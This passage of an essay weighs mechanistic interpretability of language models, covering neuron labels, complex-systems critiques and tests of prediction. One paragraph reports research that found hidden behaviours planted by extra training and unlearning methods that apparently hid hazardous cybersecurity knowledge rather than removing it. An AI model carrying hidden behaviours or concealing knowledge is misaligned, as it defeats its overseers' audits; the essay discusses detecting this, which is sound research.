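The lack of a short description would be a permanent limit, but a fairly harmless one. A phone book has no short description either, but people understand it because they know how its entries are arranged and can look up any of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found some evidence that facts in language models can be understood in this way. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts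 related to the fact.

The part of a model that can't be compressed would be more worrying if it determined what the model does with its facts than if it only stored them. Nobody knows how much of a large model can be described compactly, as the curve detectors can, and how much has to be listed entry by entry, like a phone book.

### Complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the approach of explaining a model from its parts upwards. They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from interactions among a huge number of parts.

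The comparison between a neural network and the weather is fair, but researchers have much better access to a network. They can record every activation, run the same input again and change a single number, whereas meteorologists can't rerun a past day's weather with one condition changed. This access makes experiments easier, but it doesn't make the network any simpler.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that complex systems rarely have explanations in terms of a few parts and simple mechanisms. Some do, at least for particular effects. Sickle-cell disease, for example, comes from a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin. How often language models have such simple explanations is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. But in the small story-writing model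 described earlier, explaining one feature at a time left out most of what was happening in the model.

Interactions also far outnumber parts. Most of them probably don't matter, but a list of labels doesn't show which ones do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people succeed with complex systems by studying them at a higher level. Forecasters, for example, use pressure and temperature rather than the paths of molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would therefore start with representations spread over many neurons and test how these affect behaviour, an approach known as representation engineering.

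Starting with a higher-level description seems sensible, and much of the work on probes and steering already does so. But while physicists know why they can replace a vast number of molecules with a temperature, and roughly when they can't, nobody has a comparable account of why a direction labelled "honesty" should stand for all the relevant computation. Researchers still have to check whether the label is right, and may have to look at the parts to do so.

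Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the disappointing results of years of work on mechanisms. Cammarata answers that researchers were using weak tools on badly behaved networks and then gave up on neurons too early. This is reasonable if the new results hold up, but supporters of any disappointing programme could say something similar. Anthropic's interpretability team had as much reason as anyone to persist, and Lindsey reports that it has shifted its priorities away from full explanation.

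### Describing neurons and explaining behaviour

In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published automated descriptions of every neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 459,000 in total. In an exchange in October 2026, a Transluce researcher said that neuron descriptions had not explained complex behaviour.

A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a language model that makes "John" more likely in prompts about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Better descriptions could therefore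 replace many labels like this one.

An explanation of behaviour has to connect individual labels, so better labels alone would not be enough. Suppose an answer depends on 20 neurons, and each neuron's label has a 90% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 labels are correct is only about 12%. The explanation might still hold if a few labels were wrong, but researchers would need interventions to find out which errors mattered.

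This helps explain why experts disagree so widely about how much anyone understands. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and says that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, much as knowing most of the words in a language is different from being able to follow an argument in it.

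In the October exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, asked for a model's thoughts to be predicted in advance. This is a much harder test than labelling a neuron after seeing its activations, when the label can still be adjusted to fit them.

A fair test also needs a baseline. If a prompt mentions Dallas and asks for the capital of its state, anyone can guess that the model will represent Texas. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. The discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance might pass this test. A person reading the first line of a new couplet could guess the rhyme, but would have no reason to expect the model to represent it before starting the second line. Someone who knew about the planning could predict this and then check. That would be a modest success by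 Yudkowsky's standard, and it wouldn't require a full description of any feature.

Partial descriptions have also helped researchers explain model behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models' neurons before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced. The paper also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. The selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

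A full description wouldn't guarantee that anyone could predict what a model will compute. The programmer of a chess engine can read every line of its code and still have to run it to find out what it will play in a difficult position, and there may be no quicker way. But the programmer can predict that the engine won't give away its queen for nothing, because that follows from how the search is designed.
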